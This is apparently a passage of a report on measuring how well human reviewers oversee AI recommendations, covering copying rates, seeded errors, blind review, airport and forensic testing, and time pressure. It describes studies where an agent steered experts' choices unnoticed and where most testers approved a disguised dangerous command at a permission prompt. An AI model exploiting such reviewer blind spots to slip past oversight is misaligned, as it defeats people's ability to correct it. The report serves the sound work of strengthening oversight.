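To distinguish independent agreement from copying, an organisation can have the reviewer record a first judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation and a final decision after seeing it. The software should lock the first judgement once it is recorded.

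Suppose the lender does this with the underwriter who copies 70% of recommendations. Before the reveal, the underwriter agrees with the AI on 984 of the 1,500 applications and disagrees on 516. The AI is right on 228 of those 516.

| | Applications | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed from the start | 984 | 92.7% |
| Disagreed, then switched to the AI's answer | 361 | 44.2% |
| Disagreed and kept their own answer | 155 | 44.2% |

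An ordinary log would record the first two rows as 1,345 acceptances. But where the underwriter switched to the AI's decision, the AI was wrong more often than right. The lender could send all 516 initial disagreements to a second underwriter, including those where the first underwriter switched.

Switch rates measure how often the reviewer adopts the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it. On yes-or-no decisions, the switch rate towards right advice equals relative AI reliance, and the switch rate towards wrong advice equals 100% minus relative self-reliance. Both switch rates are 70% for the copying underwriter, who corrects about 160 errors but gives up about 202 correct answers. An underwriter who switched towards right advice 70% of the time and towards wrong advice 20% of the time would correct the same 160 errors, give up only about 58 correct answers, and reach an accuracy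 of 86.8%.

Even for this more discerning underwriter, the AI is right in 92.7% of the cases where the two agree at the start, but only 89.2% of those where they agree at the end. The lender should therefore act on the final decision but use the underwriter's first judgement to estimate how likely the AI is to be right.

Recording a first judgement makes copying visible without necessarily preventing it, as the doctors who abandoned correct answers in the heart-sound trial showed. It also takes time. A cheaper method is to hide the recommendation on a random sample of cases and compare the agreement rates. If underwriters agree with the AI on 65.6% of applications when they can't see its recommendation and 89.7% when they can, then

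share copied = (89.7 − 65.6) ÷ (100 − 65.6) = 70%.

The lender can do this calculation without knowing the right answers, but it has to assume that staff work equally carefully in both conditions when they aren't copying. It also can't tell which individual acceptances were copies.

### Agreement and influence in four medical studies

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed four medical studies in which clinicians recorded a decision before and after seeing AI advice. Their influence index is the chance-adjusted agreement between the AI and the clinicians' final decisions, minus the same measure for their first decisions. An index of zero means clinicians agreed with the AI no more after seeing its advice than before.

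| Task | Final agreement | Decisions switched to match the AI | Agreed decisions that were wrong | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 7% | 11% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 79% | 10% | 27% | 0.18 |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 19% | 4% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 3% | 9% | 0.00 |

Final agreement was almost the same for the X-rays and the MRI scans, but the X-ray readers switched to the AI's answer about six times as often. The X-ray result is rough because it comes from seven orthopaedists who each read 12 images. The MRI index of zero is also doubtful because the paper reports indices between 0.03 and 0.18 for every subgroup of the same radiologists. Still, the subgroups' switch rates were all 10% or lower.

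The radiologists in the MRI study often kept a wrong first answer when the AI was right, which Campagner and colleagues treat as a problem. This independence meant the AI helped them little, but it also made their agreement with the AI better evidence that it was right. The radiologists were right on 79% of scans before seeing the advice, and the AI was right on 80%. If their errors had been independent, the radiologists and the AI would have agreed on about 67% of scans and been wrong on about 6% of those. The actual figures were close, at 71% and 9%. The AI's error rate was therefore 9% when the radiologists agreed with it, compared with 20% overall.

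The ECG study looks more like a case of shared blind spots. Clinicians and the AI agreed on a wrong answer in about 21% of all decisions (27% of 79%). The paper's figures imply that clinicians switched to wrong advice in less than 2% of decisions, so they had already made most of the shared errors before seeing the advice. Clinicians were wrong 44% of the time and the AI 30%, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in only about 13% of decisions. The researchers simulated the AI, so the overlap partly depends on which traces they chose for it to get wrong. Their framework also records each answer only as right or wrong, so two different wrong diagnoses may count as agreement.

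Averages can hide differences between novices and experts. In the ECG study, novices who saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation changed their answer in about a quarter of cases, always to match the AI. Experts changed theirs in fewer than a tenth. When a novice's final answer agrees with the AI, it is therefore more likely than an expert's to have been copied from it.

Such studies calculate switch rates in different ways, so their rates may not be directly comparable. Campagner and colleagues divide switches by all recommendations, while other researchers divide them by initial disagreements. In the earlier example of 100 loan applications, Reviewer C switched 42 times after 60 initial disagreements, so C's rate is 42% by the first method and 70% by the second.

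A recommendation can also change a reviewer's confidence without changing their answer. Campagner and colleagues include changes in confidence in a combined score for appropriate reliance. When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts towards the score only if the clinician becomes more confident. A clinician who is already certain can't, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate bad decisions.

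### Experts who took the AI's side

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who work with an AI agent make the important decisions themselves. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption with 50 professionals trained in estimating cause and effect from data. Each used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

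The work involved four analytical choices, each with two defensible options. One choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Participants didn't know about the coin flips. The agent had to argue honestly. It also had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

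Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. Because a coin flip picked that option, people choosing independently would have matched it half the time. An 86% rate would be expected if participants copied the agent in 72% of decisions and chose independently in the rest. The lender's hypothetical underwriter, who copies 70% of recommendations, is therefore not an extreme case.

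Both options were defensible, so participants didn't necessarily make bad decisions. They may have been persuaded by a good argument rather than just going along with the agent. But an analyst who has heard the case for only one option hasn't provided a second opinion on it. KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of decisions. Asking participants to judge first might have reduced the agent's influence but would not have removed it, because participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

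The agent's influence was harder to see in the final recommendation. Its assigned preference for that recommendation changed the result by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. However, its preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An organisation that reviews only the last step could miss most of the agent's influence.

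Participants' explanations rarely revealed that influence either. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar result from a study without AI. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

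A lender that asks staff to give reasons for accepting a recommendation should therefore not treat a convincing reason as proof that they judged the case independently. It could compare their reasons with the AI's explanation, since close repetition suggests copying, but an underwriter could also have reworded a reason taken from the AI.

The size of the effect may be different in ordinary work. Herdagdelen and colleagues told the agent to favour one side, used a single task with artificial data, and recruited people who knew the methods but not the subject. They also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. But an agent can favour some options without being told to. In a separate check that KIberblick describes, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs without such an instruction. Two analysts who each used it would therefore often agree, and a manager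 who took this as independent confirmation could be counting the agent's choices twice.

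## Testing reviewers with known errors

An organisation can measure its reviewers' detection rate by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong into their ordinary cases without telling them which ones they are. These recommendations are called seeded errors.

Suppose the lender mixes 40 recommendations it knows to be wrong and 40 it knows to be correct into its staff's work. Staff override 30 of the wrong ones and 2 of the correct ones, so the estimated detection rate (d) is 75% and the estimated false-override rate (f) is 5%. The lender needs to include correct recommendations because a reviewer who overrode everything would catch all 40 errors.

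The lender can then estimate e, the share of real recommendations that are wrong. The override rate equals e × d + (1 − e) × f, so if staff override 21.8% of escalated applications,

e = (21.8 − 5) ÷ (75 − 5) = 24%.

Testing reviewers with seeded errors works only if they treat the seeded cases like real ones and the errors are about as hard to spot as the AI's own.

### Blind second review

Another method is to have a second reviewer decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping, but the lender also needs a sample of overrides to calculate both rates.

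Of the 1,500 escalated applications, Reviewer A accepted the AI's recommendation on 1,173 and overrode it on 327. The lender sends 200 of the acceptances and 100 of the overrides to a second underwriter, who finds that the AI was wrong in 15 of the acceptances and 83 of the overrides. Scaling up these results gives about 88 errors that A missed (15/200 × 1,173) and about 271 that A caught (83/100 × 327), so d is 271 ÷ 359, or 75%. A also overrode about 56 of an estimated 1,141 correct recommendations, so f is 5%.

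The second underwriter also makes mistakes, which can make A's detection rate look much too low. If the second underwriter is wrong on 10% of files, the rate will appear to be about 57%. Most of A's acceptances were right, so even a small error rate leads the second underwriter to dispute many correct ones. In the sample of 200, the second underwriter would dispute about 32 acceptances, and A would have been right about more than half of those. The lender should therefore send every disagreement to a third, more experienced person. If that person is always right, the estimate becomes 78%, which is slightly too high because nobody rechecks the files on which both underwriters made the same mistake.

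The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, uses blind second review for firearms evidence. Normally, a second examiner can see the first one's notes and conclusions. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports on 40 cases in which the centre hid this information. The two examiners reached different conclusions in eight cases and settled all eight by discussion. An organisation that copies this should keep both original conclusions, since one examiner may have given way to the other. The examiners also knew the verification was blind, which may have made them more careful.

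### Sampling released cases

Neither method covers the cases that the AI decided alone. To estimate escalation recall, the lender also has to sample released cases and have people decide them blind.

If a check of 500 of the month's 8,500 released applications finds 14 errors, the estimated error rate is 2.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 4.2%. That is between 115 and 361 errors among all the released applications. The AI escalated 360 errors, so its recall could be anywhere from 50% to 76%. Because few released applications contain errors, even a sample of 500 gives only a rough estimate of recall.

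Resolving disagreements matters even more here. An underwriter who is wrong on 5% of files would report about 38 errors in this sample instead of 14, and recall would seem to be 36%. The lender could sample more heavily just above the escalation threshold, where it expects more errors, and weight the results accordingly. But it should still include some of the AI's most confident decisions, or it would never find out if the AI was overconfident.

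### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In Anthropic's experiment with its programming agent Claude Code, each participant received one seeded error. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one routine permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did not run anything dangerous.

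Only 143 of the 1,053 testers caught the command, a detection rate of 13.6%. The standard error is 1.06 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 15.6%, so chance in the selection of testers can't explain the low rate.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is less certain than the overall rate, because Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group. If 100 testers saw the command after 50 prompts and 5 caught it, the true rate could be from 2% to 11%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the late group may have had a larger share of people who approve prompts quickly.

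The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose, and some may have reasonably assumed that no command could do real damage. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. The task also involved software, and a loan officer reading a file has more time and context than someone approving a command.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to support making auto mode, an automated check, the default. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and the published results don't include a false-override rate for the testers or for auto mode in this experiment.

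The testers would have added little to the automated check. They caught 137 of the 937 commands that it blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%), so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The commands that the software missed were also harder for people to catch, just as the underwriters and the AI had shared blind spots.

### How many seeded cases are enough

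Giving each reviewer one seeded error can measure a group's detection rate, but it provides almost no information about any individual's. The table shows how much the measured rate can vary by chance for two reviewers, one who catches 60% of errors in the long run and one who catches 75%. Each range covers about 95% of results.

| Seeded errors per reviewer | Reviewer who catches 60% | Reviewer who catches 75% |
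|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39–81% | 56–94% |
| 50 | 46–74% | 63–87% |
| 100 | 50–70% | 67–83% |
| 150 | 52–68% | 68–82% |

With 20 seeded errors each, the worse reviewer could easily get the better score. The usual formula for the number needed per reviewer is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂)] ÷ (d₁ − d₂)².

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For detection rates of 60% and 75%, n = 7.84 × 0.4275 ÷ 0.0225, or about 150 seeded errors for each reviewer. Comparing one reviewer with a fixed standard of 75% takes about 70 errors, because the standard has no sampling error.

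Suppose the lender adds three seeded errors for every 100 escalated applications, or 45 a month. If five underwriters share the work, each sees nine a month and would need almost 17 months to reach 150, while the team would need a little over three. The lender can find out within a year whether its staff's detection rate has fallen from 75% to 60%, but it can't fairly rank the five underwriters. Seeding 150 errors a month would be faster but would cost $7,500 at $50 per review. The formula also assumes that results are independent, so the lender would need more tests if it reused the same few files.

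### Projected threats at airports

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for decades. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the US aviation regulator introduced threat image projection to make screeners more diligent and record their responses. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to proposals about radar monitors and industrial inspectors that were already common in 1964.

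The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into between 1% and 4% of the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it inserted the item. If it did, the screener examines the image again without the item. If not, staff search the bag.

A screener's score is their detection rate, the share of projected items they detect. Under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must take extra training. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) write in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that these screeners can return to screening only after passing a test. Some airports also tie rewards or penalties to the score.

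It was unclear whether the scores justified this weight until Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues published *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport to measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. About 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, for scores with personal consequences. Reaching 0.9 took 357 projections per screener in the first half-year of the data and 728 in the last, more than any screener had seen.

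The number rose because the test had become too easy. As average scores approached and then passed 90%, screeners' scores differed too little for the test to separate them. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images, but the data can't show which.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher projection scores did better in these tests, so the scores measure something useful. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the projected ones. An organisation can therefore use seeded errors to compare groups or follow a trend, but a 90% score doesn't mean that reviewers catch 90% of real errors.

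The usual airport system also can't measure false alarms well. Screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid, and the system can't separate those rejections from mistaken suspicions. Some systems instead show complete prepared images, including images of harmless bags, so they can measure both detection and false alarm rates. The lender's known-correct recommendations also make it possible to measure false alarms.

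### When errors are rare

Rare targets are easier to miss. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, so its reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded more evidence before reporting a target, and so missed more, but they didn't become reliably worse at telling targets from other items. The shift in how much evidence they demanded was larger when they learned after every decision whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there had been no target. Smaller studies tended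 to find larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated.

Seeding makes errors more common, so it can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters on a screen, with added trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, this raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68% to 76%, without a detectable rise in false alarms. An earlier method that used bursts of frequent targets did increase false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

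This matters more when the AI is rarely wrong. Among the lender's escalated applications, adding three seeded errors per 100 raises the share of wrong recommendations from 24% to about 26%, which staff would hardly notice. If an AI is wrong on only 1% of its recommendations, the same seeding rate nearly quadruples the share to 3.9%. In that case, the detection rate measured with seeding may overstate what reviewers would catch without it. The problem is worst in a short audit, because vigilance may fall again once the audit ends. If the lender seeds errors permanently, it measures detection under its staff's normal working conditions and may also benefit from the extra vigilance.

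That benefit may be limited to the kinds of error that are seeded. When Becker and colleagues' extra trials contained only one of two possible targets, detection of the other did not improve. If every seeded error is a forged payslip, staff may get better at finding forged payslips but not at noticing undeclared debts. Extra test cases may also be a poor substitute for a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two readers.

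### Seeded errors that look like tests

A seeded error can be too easy to spot because it is unrealistic. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images, 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

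The Houston laboratory has had more success in hiding its tests. Its staff submit invented cases through the police property room, and by the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of them and recognised 51. They recognised some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer or the case numbers were consecutive. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's collection. The laboratory gives a gift card to analysts who identify a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess, so it learns which details to fix.

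Seeded errors that reviewers recognise as tests should not count towards the detection rate. If the lender's staff catch 75% of all seeded errors, including 20% of the total that they recognised as tests, their detection rate on the rest is (75 − 20) ÷ 80, or 69%.

Hiding a testing programme from staff probably isn't possible or fair, but they don't need to know which cases are tests. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study of US laboratories that found more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared ones. Peter Stout, a co-author of the Houston studies, told Undark (2026) that "something different" seems to happen when examiners know they are being tested. Disguised, or blind, testing is still unusual. CSAFE, a US forensic statistics centre, describes a 2014 survey in which 98% of forensic laboratories tested their staff's proficiency but only 10% used blind tests.

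All 901 completed Houston cases were satisfactory, which is reassuring but leaves no differences between analysts to measure. The laboratory has made some firearms tests harder, for example by using bullets from two guns of the same type. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no wrong matches or wrong exclusions in 51 cases, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of comparisons that had a definite answer. The laboratory accepts inconclusive answers where the evidence is poor. A lender whose staff can ask for more documents should count those requests separately, since staff could avoid failing any test by asking every time.

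The answer key can also be wrong. In one Houston case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was meant to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the people preparing the test had contaminated the sample.

The best source of realistic seeded errors is probably the AI's own past mistakes. The lender can take errors that blind second review has uncovered, change the identifying details, and put the files back into the queue months later. These files should include wrong approvals and wrong refusals of varying difficulty. This method misses errors that nobody has found, and it favours files with a clear answer, such as those with a miscalculated income, over files where the right decision depends on whether the applicant will repay.

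### Testing in a live workflow without harming anyone

The safest seeded case concerns a person who doesn't exist. Houston's quality staff use a name generator and keep the test data out of national records. For fingerprints, they registered volunteers under false names in the local database and invented only property and other non-violent crimes, because examiners search state and federal databases for more serious crimes. A lender would similarly have to block invented applications from triggering a payment, a credit-bureau enquiry or an entry in its lending statistics, and should check these blocks before the first test.

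Changing the AI's recommendation on a real application is riskier. The software would have to hold the underwriter's decision until it had revealed the test. Someone else should then decide the application using the genuine recommendation, because the false one may still influence the first underwriter. Airports can let the same screener look again because removing the projected image of a gun leaves an ordinary bag on the screen.

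A hospital should not show a false recommendation for a patient who is waiting for treatment. It can instead use old scans with a confirmed diagnosis and an invented identity. A radiologist who finds a bleed may phone the ward, so someone who knows about the test has to take that call. Houston warns the police officers named on its invented requests for the same reason. The test scans also take time away from real patients. If a hospital pauses them whenever the department is busy, it will never measure review when mistakes may be most likely, so it should add staff time to cover the tests.

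People outside the reviewing team should prepare the cases and keep the answers. In Houston, a separate quality division does this and reports directly to senior management. It aims to run tests equal to 5% of completed casework, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. The ICO lists a related exercise, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as one way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

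Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast testing reviewers with checklists, which can confirm that a reviewer had training or a stop button but not that the reviewer catches errors. Tests are expensive, however, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest using tests where a checklist gives no clear answer. It is also unsettled how often to repeat tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

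An organisation should decide in advance what it will do about a bad result. If the lender's staff catch only 40% of seeded errors, they have probably missed many real ones too. Retraining the staff would help future applicants, but the lender would also have to reopen recent decisions to find the people those missed errors affected.

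## Review under time pressure

A reviewer who catches 75% of seeded errors in a quiet week may catch far fewer in a busy one. Langer and colleagues say effective oversight depends partly on time and resources, but much of the research leaves out time pressure. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), for example, experts checked an AI's grading of tests without direct time pressure. The paper notes that real oversight involves longer and repeated sessions.

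### Deadlines, queues and fatigue

If a lender's software gives an underwriter a deadline of five minutes per application, the underwriter may have to skip something, such as an employer's letter that the AI could not use. Hurried people tend either to work through the same information faster or to look only at what seems most important. Experiments have given mixed results on whether they then give more weight to bad signs or to good ones, so a deadline could increase wrong refusals or wrong approvals.

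An underwriter with a long queue can still spend half an hour on a difficult file, but everyone else in the queue then waits longer. Underwriters therefore have to choose which files get their time, and may do the easy ones first. Accuracy could stay steady on some cases and fall sharply on others, and an average would hide the difference.

Fatigue can lower accuracy even when reviewers have plenty of time for each case. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, perhaps because they were tired or had just got used to approving them. A break might help a tired reviewer, though a longer deadline wouldn't.

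Time pressure should make reviewers more likely to choose the quicker action, so the lender's staff would agree more often and doctors who receive drug alerts would override more often. Both groups would respond less to whether the recommendation is right.

### Experiments with a clock

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether students would pass a course. Participants practised on 15 students and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. They then made 36 predictions with the AI's answer on the screen, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. For eight of the students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction.

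Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The estimated gain was about 1 percentage point per extra second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). On the other 28 students, participants disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit. Extra time therefore helped them reject errors they knew enough to notice, without making them more likely to disagree in general.

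This would have been hard to detect from the override rate, which rose only from about 18% to about 23% because each block contained two reversed predictions and seven others.

Participants could not move on until the time ran out, so they gained nothing by rushing. Reviewers who can go home once the queue is empty might not use extra time as well.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) also measured how time pressure affects people working without AI. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A second-best answer earned half a point, so the AI alone scored 70%.

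In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had no timer, while others saw two countdowns, one for the session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The last two columns give the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants followed.

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
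|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI's answer shown first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own judgement first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Among people who saw the AI's answer first, the timer raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points but lowered the score by only 3. Without AI, the timer lowered the score by 15 points. Seeing the AI's answer first therefore raised the score by 11 points without the timer and by 23 points with it.

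When timed, people who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer took about a third longer per puzzle than those who saw the answer first. Those who judged first relied less on flawed recommendations, but their scores were not detectably better.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes, and over-reliance did not rise significantly. Participants who had worked under the timers stayed fast after they were removed, which made the two conditions hard to compare. The lender's staff might similarly keep the habits of a busy month after the queue clears.

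Participants who followed many flawed recommendations in the first half of the main experiment tended to do so in the second half too. When the researchers split participants into two equal groups by how much they over-relied on the AI, the group that over-relied less scored higher than both the AI and people working alone, even with the timer. The other group did not consistently beat the AI.

On hard puzzles with the timer, over-reliers scored 70% when they judged first and 55% when they saw the AI's answer first. The other group scored about the same either way but was faster when it saw the AI's answer first. This was an exploratory analysis, but it suggests the lender could save time by requiring a first judgement only from staff who tend to accept wrong recommendations.

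### When the hurry comes after the first judgement

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had participants solve spatial problems and estimate quantities, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. They varied how long participants had to make the first judgement and how long they had to weigh the suggestion. Less time to weigh the suggestion made people less likely to follow it, while the effects of less time for the first judgement differed between tasks.

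This seems to conflict with the other two studies, in which hurried people agreed with the AI more. A possible explanation is that people in a hurry keep whichever answer they already have, because changing it takes time. Time pressure would then increase agreement when people see the recommendation first, and reduce it when they have already made their own judgement. Cao and colleagues did find that participants generally kept their first responses.

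The explanation doesn't fit all the data, because Swaroop's participants who judged first followed flawed recommendations slightly more often with the timer, not less often. But that timer covered both phases, so it is hard to know which phase mattered.

The order of steps therefore affects how the lender should interpret agreement rates. If its software records a staff member's first judgement and then allows 20 seconds for the final decision, staff may keep their own answers because they have no time to consider the AI's. Their low agreement rate would look like independent judgement, but some of them would be rejecting good advice.

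### Tests with doctors

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI, a working system, was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to work, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The time limit did not make such switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

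The finding about frequency is weak evidence. Seven per cent of 560 estimates is about 39, or roughly 20 in each time condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase.

Reliance on the AI did rise under time pressure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion paper, measures reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), and reports averages of 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one. The experts' average confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5, so a hospital that asked its doctors how confident they felt would probably not have noticed the increase in reliance.

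With the AI's help, the experts also lost less overall accuracy under time limits. Practice could explain part of this benefit, since the AI-assisted round always came second. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Earlier research is divided too. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which time pressure increased dependence on automation, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which time pressure reduced it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the task.

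### When following the AI in haste is the better policy

Relying more on AI under time pressure can be sensible if the pressure reduces people's accuracy more than the AI's. In *The PERFORM Study*, junior doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of clinical questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. Language models scored 76.9% and 67.5%. The timed questions were also harder, and the doctors' timed score is 56.5% after adjusting for this. The doctors did not have AI help, so the study doesn't measure reliance, but many of them would probably have scored higher by accepting the models' answers when time was short.

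Whether a hurried reviewer should override at all depends on how often the AI is wrong. On yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors only if it corrects more recommendations than it spoils:

e × d > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose a hurried underwriter has a false-override rate (f) of 5%. Among the lender's escalated applications, where the AI is wrong 24% of the time, the underwriter reduces errors if the detection rate (d) is above 16%. If the AI is wrong only 6% of the time, d has to be above 78%. An underwriter with a detection rate of 50% would therefore reduce errors among the escalated applications but add errors where the AI is wrong only 6% of the time.

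If accepting every recommendation is the best that hurried staff can do, the lender should release those cases and spend the time elsewhere. Rastogi and colleagues propose giving the minimum time to cases where the AI is confident and all the remaining time to the others. They prove that this rule is optimal if extra time makes people more accurate on low-confidence cases and less accurate on high-confidence ones, where they might reject a good recommendation after overthinking it.

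In a second experiment, participants had 25 seconds for cases where the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the rest. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. But when participants could also see the AI's confidence, they were better at rejecting wrong predictions that had low confidence. If the AI is overconfident, this rule gives reviewers the least time for its most confident errors, so the minimum time should still be long enough for a real check.

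### Three reviewers and 420 hours

Suppose the lender has three reviewers who can each spend 140 hours a month on escalated applications. Their combined 420 hours allow 16.8 minutes for each of 1,500 cases. If the lender doubles escalation to 3,000 cases without hiring anyone, each case gets 8.4 minutes.

Suppose also that the larger group contains 450 of the AI's 600 errors instead of 360, so escalation recall rises from 60% to 75%. The table assumes that halving the time per case lowers the detection rate from 75% to 50% and leaves the false-override rate at 5%. Rastogi and colleagues found that detection of planted errors was 19 points lower at 10 seconds than at 25, but that result can't be reliably converted into minutes per loan file.

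| | 1,500 cases, three reviewers | 3,000 cases, three reviewers | 3,000 cases, six reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | 16.8 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| AI errors escalated | 360 | 450 | 450 |
| Detection rate (assumed) | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| AI errors corrected | 270 | 225 | 338 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 57 | 128 | 128 |
| Errors left in all 10,000 decisions | 387 | 503 | 390 |
| Override rate | 21.8% | 11.8% | 15.5% |

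With the same three reviewers, the lender sends 90 more errors to staff but corrects 45 fewer. Staff would have to keep catching more than 60% of the errors they receive to correct more than before.

Even six reviewers would not reduce the total number of errors. The additional 1,500 cases contain only 90 AI errors. Staff would correct about 68 of these but would also override about 71 correct recommendations. They might make fewer false overrides on these easier cases, so the extra reviews might reduce errors overall, though perhaps not by enough to justify three more salaries.

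The override rate is a poor guide to what went wrong. It falls by 10 points when the three reviewers take on twice as many cases, but only about 4 of those points are due to hurry, and the other 6 or so are because the added recommendations are more often right.

The lender could also divide the time unevenly. If staff spent 2 minutes on each added case, they would still have 14.8 minutes for each of the original 1,500. Or they could keep spending 16.8 minutes on every case, and the backlog would grow by 1,500 applications a month.

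### A software company that doubled its output

A large field study seems to contradict this calculation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set its developers the goal of doubling their output with AI. By the end of the study, output per developer had doubled, and the company was producing 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of changes per reviewer had roughly doubled. Yet the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise.

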